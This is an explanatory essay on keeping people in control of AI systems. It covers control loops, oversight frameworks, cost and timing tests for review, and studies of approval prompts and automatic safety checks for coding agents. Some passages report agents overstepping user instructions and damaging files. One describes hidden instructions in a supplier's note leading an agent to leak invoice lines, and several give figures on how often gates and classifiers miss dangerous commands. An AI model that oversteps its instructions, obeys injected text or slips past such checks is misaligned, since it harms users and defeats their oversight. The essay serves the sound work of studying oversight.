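# Keeping people in control of AI-enabled systems in personal, economic and military use

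## Control loops and the place of a person in them

Human control of AI systems means directing, checking, correcting and stopping software that acts on people's behalf. AI systems now buy goods, write software, dose medicines, screen job applicants, trade securities and propose military targets. In many of these jobs the system takes the final step itself, whereas older software gave advice and left that step to a person. Lawmakers and companies often respond by asking for "a human in the loop". The phrase comes from control engineering, and what it requires is hard to specify without first defining the loop.

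A control loop is a cycle in which a system measures a result, compares it with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. The household thermostat is the usual example. Someone sets it to 20 degrees. The thermostat measures 18, turns the heating on, measures again, and turns the heating off when the room reaches 20. Engineers call the returning measurement "feedback". The thermostat works without any information about why the room is cold, since it responds to a low reading in the same way whether the cause is an open window or a hard frost.

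An AI system can run the same cycle with much more in each step. When a company uses one to pay invoices, the system senses by reading the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record. It decides by comparing them with its goal, which is to pay each supplier what it is owed. It acts by sending money, and the bank's confirmation becomes an input to the next cycle. Anyone can check a room's temperature against a number on a dial, but somebody has to turn "pay what we owe" into rules or examples, and a payment can satisfy the rules and still be wrong. Suppose an invoice for €4,800 of office chairs arrives with a new bank account number. The chairs were delivered and the price matches. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have altered the invoice, and the system cannot tell which from the three documents.

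### In, on and out of the loop

A clerk in the accounts department could have one of three roles when that invoice arrives. With a human in the loop, the system prepares the payment but doesn't send it until the clerk approves. With a human on the loop, the system schedules the payment for five o'clock and sends it unless the clerk, who is watching the queue, cancels it. With the human out of the loop, the system pays within a second of matching the documents. The clerk may find the payment in the ledger the next morning and try to recover the money, but nobody could have stopped the payment.

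If the clerk forgets to review a payment, an honest supplier has to wait for the money when the system needs the clerk's approval, but a fraudster gets paid when the system sends the money unless the clerk stops it.

### From the signal tower to the ten levels

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the general theory of such loops in *Cybernetics* (1948). He took the word from the Greek for steersman and treated control in machines and in animals as one subject. A cybernetic system consists of machines, people or both, and steers itself through control loops. Wiener's example of a loop with a person in it is a railway signalman, who pulls levers to move signals and switches down the line. Snow may have bent a signal arm, or a switch may have frozen, so each device sends its actual position back to the tower, and the signalman acts on that information. Interlocks between the levers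 prevent him from setting some of the more disastrous combinations. Wiener then gives the thermostat as an example of a loop with no person in it.

The book also works out how strongly a loop should correct. In the simplest case a device multiplies its input X by a strength A. The loop measures the output, multiplies it by a factor λ and subtracts the result from the input, which gives:

output = X · A / (1 + λA)

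If λ is 1, a device of strength 10 yields about 0.91 X, and the same device at half strength still yields about 0.83 X. The loop makes up for most of the weakness without anyone diagnosing it. Delay can make the loop unstable. If the device merely passes its input on after a fixed lag, the loop is stable only while λ is below 1. Above that, each swing is larger than the one before. People who correct late run a similar risk. A manager who tightens the payment rules because of last quarter's errors may be correcting a fault that no longer exists.

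In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) explained these ideas to general readers and added a warning. A control loop moves a system towards a goal, but someone has to choose the goal, and he thought his contemporaries had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. The 1954 revision argued that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be completely literal-minded, while one that can learn is in no way bound to decide as people would have decided. In both cases, the people who hand over a choice remain responsible for it. Wiener worried less about machines seizing power than about some people using machines to increase their control over everyone else.

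Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. It covered supervisory control, in which a computer runs the inner loop, such as holding a depth or closing a gripper, while a person sets the goals, watches and steps in. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the spread of jobs that gave operators very high responsibility and very little to do. That same year, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that automation often makes the remaining human work harder.

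Sheridan and Verplank also ranked the ways of dividing a decision between person and computer on a scale of ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, and applied to the invoice for the chairs their version runs like this:

| Level | What the computer does | Place of the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the clerk decides and pays | In the loop |
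| 2 | Lists all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the clerk approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the clerk a limited time to veto, then pays | On the loop |
| 7 | Pays, then always informs the clerk | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Pays, and informs the clerk only on request | Out of the loop |
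| 9 | Pays, and informs the clerk only if its own program selects the case | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and pays without regard to the clerk | Out of the loop |

The last four rows assume that the bank cannot recall a payment. If it can, level 7 is more like level 6 with a longer veto period.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from level 5 to level 6, which is one more increment of machine authority on the scale, is a change in kind. Their definitions depend on what happens by default, meaning when nobody outside the process steps in. A person is in the loop, a role they call constitutive, if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, a role they call corrective, if the process produces an output by default but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override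 it. By these definitions, the clerk is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6.

It follows that a compulsory sign-off is a gate even when the clerk gives it routinely, and that a clerk who watches the queue and rightly leaves a payment alone has made no causal difference to that payment. Baum and Laux do not call this clerk idle, because the clerk would have stopped a bad invoice and much of good oversight is this kind of watching.

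A person's place in the control loop can vary within one machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver might still adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Baum and Laux count setting such limits in advance as being on the loop, along with periodically reviewing logs. This usage is broader than the common one, which considers each action separately. By their definition, a clerk who reads the ledger every Friday is on the loop of the payment process, but in the common usage the same clerk is out of the loop for Tuesday's payment for the chairs. The common usage is safer when the money has already left.

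More contentiously, they claim that oversight, the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm, is always corrective. On this view, an employee who must click "approve" on every invoice is operating the payment process rather than overseeing it. One person may hold both roles, but running a process can make it harder to judge, so they suggest that someone independent should watch the overall pattern. A critic could reply that a clerk who reads every invoice and refuses the bad ones reduces risk as much as any overseer does. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a log full of approvals proves that someone approved the invoices without showing that they read them.

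### Oversight as a second loop

In 2025 computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers met at Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre, to discuss what proper oversight would involve. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) records the discussions, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the framework that grew out of them. The framework treats oversight as a second control loop around the one that the AI system runs. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide what to do and intervene. Then they monitor again, because the intervention has changed what there is to see. Deciding to do nothing also counts as a pass through the loop. The clerk might notice that three suppliers have changed bank accounts in a week, judge that fraud is likely, decide to hold the payments, telephone the suppliers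 and watch for a fourth case.

The framework separates two layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who use it and the surrounding organisation. The oversight layer correspondingly contains the job of reducing risk, any tools that help with it, the overseers and their organisation. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologists who read the scans with its help belong to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer, as do the safety officers who check whether the software's performance is drifting. The layers describe roles, so a radiologist who overrides a wrong result and reports the pattern is acting in both.

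Oversight usually needs at least three levels. In the invoice case, a clerk works at the real-time level by stopping a single payment before it goes out. At the systemic level, an engineer studies a month of payments, finds that the system overlooks altered bank details and changes the system. At the compliance level, an officer checks the whole arrangement against law and contracts and can order a correction. People at different levels also need to communicate, since a clerk who spots a fault in the software can rarely repair it.

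Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of two overseers would take responsibility. This finding is useful, but the test was modest. It showed that the template helps people describe oversight, but did not establish whether they then catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is limited because real-time oversight may be infeasible where there are interactions among many AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a payment account).

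The second loop can also fail to close. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. This feedback went into the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it affected students. A redesigned interface made the work more stimulating and gave the tutors more contact with each other, but they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. The researchers do not generalise from eight tutors on one course, but they argue persuasively that no interface design can make up for overseers never seeing the results of their work.

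### What the person needs

Even if the loop closes, the overseer may be unable to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for a person whose job is to reduce risk.

The overseer first needs causal power, which means that some available action must really change the system or its effects. A cancel button that sends a message nobody reads is a "pseudo-option". The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, but someone who hits a stop button by reflex still has it. Finally, the overseer needs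 fitting intentions. A clerk who takes bribes from a supplier could meet the other three conditions and would still be worse than having no clerk.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so they can define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the company's software hides the change of bank account, the clerk who let the payment through is not morally responsible, whatever the job description says, because the clerk lacked the necessary knowledge. They deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts.

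Responsibility is also central to meaningful human control, a standard applied mostly to weapons. The standard requires that a person have real influence over an action and be answerable for it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a general definition in 2018, with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands the system and recognises that others may hold them to account for its effects. An invoice system fails the tracking condition if it pays into the new account at once when everyone in the company would have seen a reason to wait. It fails the tracing condition if the clerk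 does not understand it, the developer never learned how the company would use it and the manager signed the contract without reading it.

Neither condition requires a person in or on the loop. An emergency brake could meet both, while a payment system in which a bored clerk approves each transaction might meet neither. This breadth makes the definition attractive but hard to apply to a particular payment. It is unclear, for example, whose reasons the system should track if the clerk and the finance director disagree.

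A narrower test is easier to check for a particular person and a particular action. The European Union's AI Act points towards one. Langer and colleagues summarise it as requiring organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The test should also include time, because Sterz and colleagues observe that a few seconds' warning can be too short for a person to understand a case, and a split-second chance to override can be too short for them to act. It should not include good intentions, since a dishonest clerk can be in full control of a payment.

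A person controls an AI system's action if they have the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. A clerk controls a payment for chairs if the screen shows that the supplier's account is new, there is time to ring the supplier before five o'clock, the clerk knows that a changed account can mean fraud, and the company lets the clerk hold the money without a manager's consent.

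## Deciding which decisions need a person

No organisation can give an overseer the information, time, skill and authority to check every action its systems take. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its Claude models, found that people appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' steps on very simple tasks and 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Before a system starts work, someone therefore has to choose which of its decisions will get a person's attention.

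### Listing and rating the decisions

The procedure starts with a list of everything the system can do that has an effect outside it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action, which helps in drawing up the list. If an invoice system labels a bank account "changed" but pays it anyway, the label is an output, the choice to pay is a decision and the transfer is an action. A clerk who checks only the labels can miss a mistake in the decision or the transfer.

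Each item on the list then gets five ratings:

- **Severity:** how much harm a wrong action would do, including harm to people outside the organisation.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the action, how soon they must do it and at what price.
- **Error rate:** how often the system gets this kind of decision wrong, which may differ a good deal from its overall record.
- **Time available:** how long a person has between the first sign of trouble and the harm.
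- **Reservation:** whether law or ethics requires a person to decide, however good the system is.

For the invoice system, the result might look like this:

| Decision | Severity | Can someone undo it? | Error rate | Time available | Reserved to a person? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File an invoice under a cost category | Low | Yes | Moderate | Weeks | No | The system acts and a clerk checks a monthly sample |
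| Pay a known supplier's usual account | Medium | Sometimes | Low | Hours | No | Supervision: the clerk can cancel until five o'clock |
| Pay into a changed account | High | Rarely | High | Days | No | Approval by the clerk |
| Send hundreds of payments within a second | High | Rarely | Unknown | Under a second | No | A limit set in advance on the total |
| Accuse an employee of fraud | High | Hardly | Unknown | Weeks | Yes | A manager decides and the system supplies records |

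It makes sense to read the reservation column first, because a decision reserved for a person stays with a person whatever its other ratings. The time available to react comes next. If nobody could react before the harm occurs, supervision can't prevent it, so the organisation must either make the system wait for approval or limit in advance what it can do. If there is enough time, approval best suits severe and irreversible actions, supervision suits actions that a person can still stop or correct, and occasional checks are enough for trivial ones.

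The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, assesses an agent's risk by factors such as the scope of its actions, their reversibility and its autonomy. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also describes four degrees of human involvement, from most to least. In the first, a person approves every action. In the second, the agent asks for approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and in the third, only at critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, the agent completes the task without approval, and someone may audit it afterwards.

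Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to review each one. Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These ratings are a model's judgments. They also cover only one company's customers, and almost half the data came from software engineering, so the figure for a hospital or a bank would probably be different. Anthropic also assessed each call in isolation, but an agent could do something permanent through a series of steps that each look easy to undo.

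Software can screen for irreversible actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a setting in the company's coding agent that replaces most approval requests with an automatic classifier, which is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Whether a person should do this job instead depends partly on what the person would add and what their time costs.

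### The cost test

Let p be the share of the system's actions that are wrong and L the average loss from a wrong action. Without review, the average loss per action is p × L.

With review, the organisation pays c for every action, which covers the reviewer's time and the cost of delay. The reviewer stops a share d of the wrong actions. This share is the catch rate, and the errors that get through now cost p × (1 − d) × L. The reviewer will also stop some actions that were correct. If that happens to a share f of the correct actions, and each wrong override costs K, it adds (1 − p) × f × K. Review pays when the total without it is larger than the total with it:

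p × L > c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × K

Subtracting the errors that get through from both sides leaves the test:

**p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × K**

Suppose a larger company pays its suppliers in dollars. One payment in a thousand is wrong (p = 0.001), a wrong payment loses $20,000 and a review costs $2. Suppose also, for now, that the clerk never stops a correct payment. If the clerk catches half of the errors, review is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $10 per payment, five times its cost. If the clerk catches 5%, review is worth $1 and the company loses $1 on average for every payment it reviews. The break-even catch rate is 10%. The software, the payments and the clerk's wages are the same in both cases, so a company that doesn't know its catch rate cannot tell whether review is saving or losing it money.

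Even a low rate of wrong overrides matters, because nearly all the payments are correct. Suppose the clerk holds up 1% of the correct ones, at a cost of $500 each in late fees and annoyed suppliers. That adds about $5 per payment. If the clerk catches 50% of the bad payments, review is still worthwhile, with a benefit of $10 per payment and a cost of $7, but in every 10,000 payments the clerk now stops five bad ones and about a hundred good ones. At a wrong override rate of 2%, the cost rises to about $12 per payment and review no longer pays.

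The company can do much better by choosing which payments to review. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 payments go to a changed bank account, and that these include eight of the ten errors, an error rate of 4%. Ignoring wrong overrides again, reviewing these payments is worth $400 each if the clerk catches 50% of errors, and $40 each even if the clerk catches only 5%. The other 9,800 payments contain two errors, so reviewing them at a 50% catch rate is worth about $2.04 each, which barely covers the clerk's time. It therefore makes sense to use a gate for the 200 and something cheaper for the rest.

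The formula has limits. L has to include other people's losses, or a company will review too little whenever its mistakes hurt someone else. L is also an average, which is a poor guide if one of the possible errors would bankrupt the company or kill someone. And p and d may change together. If better software halves the error rate, and the clerk, seeing fewer errors, becomes half as likely to catch each one, the value of review falls to a quarter of what it was.

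### The time test

A catch rate above zero assumes that the person can act before the damage happens. For that, four intervals must together be shorter than the time the harm takes:

**noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time until the harm**

Suppose the system schedules a payment at 4:30 and sends it at 5:00. A clerk who checks the queue every ten minutes may take ten minutes to notice it, then five to read the documents, ten to ring the supplier and decide, and one to cancel. The total is 26 minutes, so the clerk can stop the payment. A second suspicious payment in the same half hour would need another 16 minutes, and it would go out before the clerk had dealt with it. The test therefore has to be met even when several alarms come at once, since that is when a software fault is likely to show.

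An approval gate passes the test by making the system wait. The delay counts towards c, and in some jobs the delay itself causes harm. If neither waiting nor watching works, the organisation can slow the system down, set limits in advance, or not use it for that job.

### What a person adds to accuracy

Passing both tests on paper does not show how well people and systems perform together. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection means finding and overriding the system's mistakes. Synergy means the person and the system together do better than either would alone. People who ask for a human in the loop often assume synergy, and researchers have tested for it many times.

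*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

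The average combines gains and losses that depended on the type of task and on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Performance fell by 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options and rose by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. However, that gain was based on only 34 results and could be chance.

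One set of experiments shows the split clearly because the interface and the pool of participants were the same in each task, and the software alone was right 73% of the time in each. When participants looked for fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, less than the software alone. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the software.

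The software got 27% of the hotel reviews wrong, and the participants' final accuracy was 69%. If they corrected half of the software's errors, they must also have changed about 24% of its correct answers to wrong ones. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the errors, even if they left every correct answer alone.

These results are a reason to be wary of adding a person simply to raise the average score, but they are weaker evidence about safety. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final choice after seeing the AI's contribution, so the experiments provide little evidence about other ways of sharing the work. Researchers also mostly measured overall accuracy, error or quality. A clerk who wrongly changes ten cost categories but stops one ruinous payment would score badly on such measures but still be worth employing.

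Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up on generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. They had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of results that also tested the AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 short of the better of the two, people alone or AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so individual entries may be wrong. Still, the pattern held with a newer technology and an almost entirely different set of studies.

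Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The earlier review had only three experiments that fixed the division of labour in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The new finding is a correlation, and studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways that explain the result. It does fit the invoice case, where a clerk who telephones the supplier adds a fact the software didn't have, instead of repeating its work by rereading the same three documents.

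### Doctors and simulated patients

In medicine, AI can quickly become the stronger partner. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who choose questions and tests, and it revises its theories as the answers arrive. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 cases of patients admitted through an emergency department, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%.

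The physicians worked on the hard cases alone. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that in real life such patients would reach specialists or whole teams, whom the study did not include. It also reports that GPT-5, the general-purpose model underlying Microsoft's system, scored 78.9% on these cases by itself. A hospital could therefore face the same question about its physicians' role without buying that system.

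Simulated cases leave out much of what a doctor does. A program answers the questions in place of a patient and, according to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's earlier paper on the method, can make up plausible results for tests missing from the original case. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) describes other problems with the emergency cases. They came from patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, which excludes many of the people who walk into an emergency room. Clinicians checked the recorded diagnosis in 71 cases and corrected 13. The study did not measure whether treatment would have been safe or whether patients would have recovered.

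For the cost test, comparing physicians with a system gives an estimate of p under exam conditions, but estimating d or f would require having physicians oversee the system. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will use the system and its results will be compared with independent physicians' assessments.

Other work suggests that the advantage is not limited to simulations. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel that included actual emergency department cases. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed the doctors. However, HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found models accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the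 other conditions a patient might have. A supervising doctor needs that list to question the model's answer.

The pooled experiments suggest that if a system diagnoses better than the doctor who checks it, letting the doctor overrule it freely will make diagnoses worse on average. The doctor may contribute more by examining the patient, noticing details missing from the medical record and discussing which treatment the patient wants.

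### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

An AI system might not be the right decision-maker even if it is more accurate than any person. Three arguments support reserving some decisions for people, and each has limits.

One reason to have a person decide is answerability. An employee who loses a job can reasonably demand that somebody justify the decision and face consequences if the justification fails. Software can produce an explanation, but it has no position to lose and nobody can hold it to its word. This argument shows that a person must answer for the decision, but not that a person must make it. The manager who chose the system and set its rules could answer for its results. Yet a manager may be able to defend a rule in general without knowing why it was right for this employee. Adding a reviewer who can't change the decision doesn't help. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly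 designed oversight gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, and creates an illusion of control.

The argument from dignity is about how a decision treats the person it affects. A system that predicts dishonesty from records judges an employee by their resemblance to other people. A manager can consider the employee's own reasons and understands what being dismissed would mean. Critics can reply that a hurried manager with a checklist does neither, and that some people would rather reveal a debt or an illness to a machine than to a stranger. The argument therefore supports having a person consider the case attentively, but gives little support to having someone merely approve the system's decision.

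Another reason to involve a person is the right to be heard, which is much older than computers. A hearing can make a decision more accurate, since an accused clerk may know that the supplier telephoned about the new account when no document records the call. People also have a claim to put their case to someone who can change the result, even if it stays the same. A hearing afterwards may be enough if the organisation can fully undo the decision, but otherwise the hearing has to come first.

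The case for human decisions has to be weighed against the harm to people who get a worse decision. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 8% of people entitled to a disability payment, and a system would wrongly refuse 5%. Among 10,000 entitled applicants, keeping the officials means 300 more people go without money they are owed. It would be hard to justify this to them by saying that a human decision respected their dignity. An organisation can also let people appeal to a person against a machine's refusal, so they can have someone to confront even if an official didn't make the original decision.

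The argument for relying on a system because it is accurate is strongest where there is a fact to find, such as bleeding in a head scan, because the patient mainly wants a correct answer. It is weaker where the question is what somebody deserves or whether to make an exception, because there may be no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. The law also draws such lines for some decisions about jobs, credit and benefits.

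Many decisions contain both elements, and an organisation can divide them. In the disability case, the system could grant the clear claims automatically and send every proposed refusal to an official, who must hear the applicant before deciding. The system would wrongly propose to refuse 500 of the 10,000 entitled applicants. If officials corrected 60% of those mistakes, 200 people would still be wrongly refused, compared with 500 under the system alone and 800 under the officials alone. The officials would also grant some claims that the system had rightly proposed to refuse, and the calculation should include those errors. The gain depends on officials correcting 60% of the system's mistakes, and they may correct fewer because they would see its proposed refusal before deciding.

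## Asking a person before the system acts

An approval gate is a point at which a system must wait for a person's yes or no. For example, an official may have to decide on every refusal the system proposes. Gates are also the most common safeguard for AI agents. Much of the evidence about gates comes from programming, where people may answer dozens of an agent's requests in a day and the software records each answer.

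### How a gate works

An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program. To act, the model writes a request that names a tool and the details of the action, such as a payment of €4,800 to a certain account. The request has no effect until the program carries it out, and the program first checks it against a list of rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a typical order, in which the program applies the rules that forbid actions, then the rules that permit them, and sends any request that no rule covers to a person.

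The person sees a prompt that describes the action and can allow or deny it. If they allow it, the program carries out the action and returns the result to the model. If they deny it, the model receives the refusal and can propose something else. The program should ask again if the details change after approval, because otherwise approval for one payment could release a different one.

Many prompts offer a third answer, "yes, and don't ask again." This standing permission adds a rule to the list, so similar requests no longer reach the person. It can be as narrow as running one particular test or as broad as running any program written in Python, which could do almost anything a computer can do, including deleting its files. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for typed commands, many of them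 as broad as the Python one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people respond to permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what was presented to them as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, the automatic check that can replace the prompts in Claude Code.

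The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The check blocked it 937 times, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two stopped the command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If an action needs approval from both the person and the check, a dangerous command goes through only in the 110 cases where both failed. The catch rate is then (937 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6%, about half a percentage point higher than the 89.0% for the check alone. Given their own catch rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. They refused six, so these commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

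Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have approved so many. But each tester encountered only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been quicker to approve requests from the start.

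Programmers report the same habit in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half said they read the requests carefully, a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything "defeats the point of being faster".

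In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The planted command is better evidence because it should have been rejected. Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. They evidently give plans more thought, although someone may reject a plan because it would build the wrong feature, without considering danger.

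### How far the figures carry

Suppose a company's programmers answer 25,000 prompts a year and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, so 25 are dangerous. If the test rates carry over, people would fail to stop about 22 of them and the check about 3. If people also had to approve everything the check let through, they would stop one more dangerous action roughly every seven years and, at ten seconds a prompt, spend about 70 hours a year doing it.

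The check can also block actions it should allow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in the ordinary work of the company's employees. At that rate the company would see about 100 wrong blocks a year. Most would do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rates carry over exactly. Anthropic sells the product, which is more attractive if it can run for hours without asking. The testers were also guarding a test environment, with nothing of their own at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That is sensible, and some of the testers may have done the same.

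People have done much better in other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that overreached. But they answered only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of them. A programmer who sees one bad request in a thousand has far less reason to stay alert.

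The automatic check is itself an AI system, and how much it catches also depends on the test. Anthropic's earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested that version on deliberately vague jobs, such as cleaning up old files when some of them belonged to other people, and it let through 81% of the unsafe actions. They caution against comparing this with Anthropic's figure, because they chose cases close to the limit of what the user had authorised. If all 25 of the company's dangerous requests were like that, the check would miss about 20, though nobody has measured how people would do on the same cases.

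Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion as its experiment, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

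The programmer Simon Willison responded on his blog the day after the announcement. He accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation, especially that it resists malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

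The gap between the testers and the check is wide enough that most of these doubts don't change the conclusion about habitual clicking. Even if people on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about four times as many as the check does. The study provides much less evidence about a person who reviews three important actions a day and has ten minutes for each.

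### What the prompt shows

Even an attentive reviewer can judge only what the approval prompt shows. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes a standard command to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. The command works as expected in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because a file in that project defines the clean-up differently. The prompt would be identical in both cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not been informative enough (some reports involved both).

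Harm can also come from several steps combined. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

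Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on 12 such requests each, half of which broke the instruction. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
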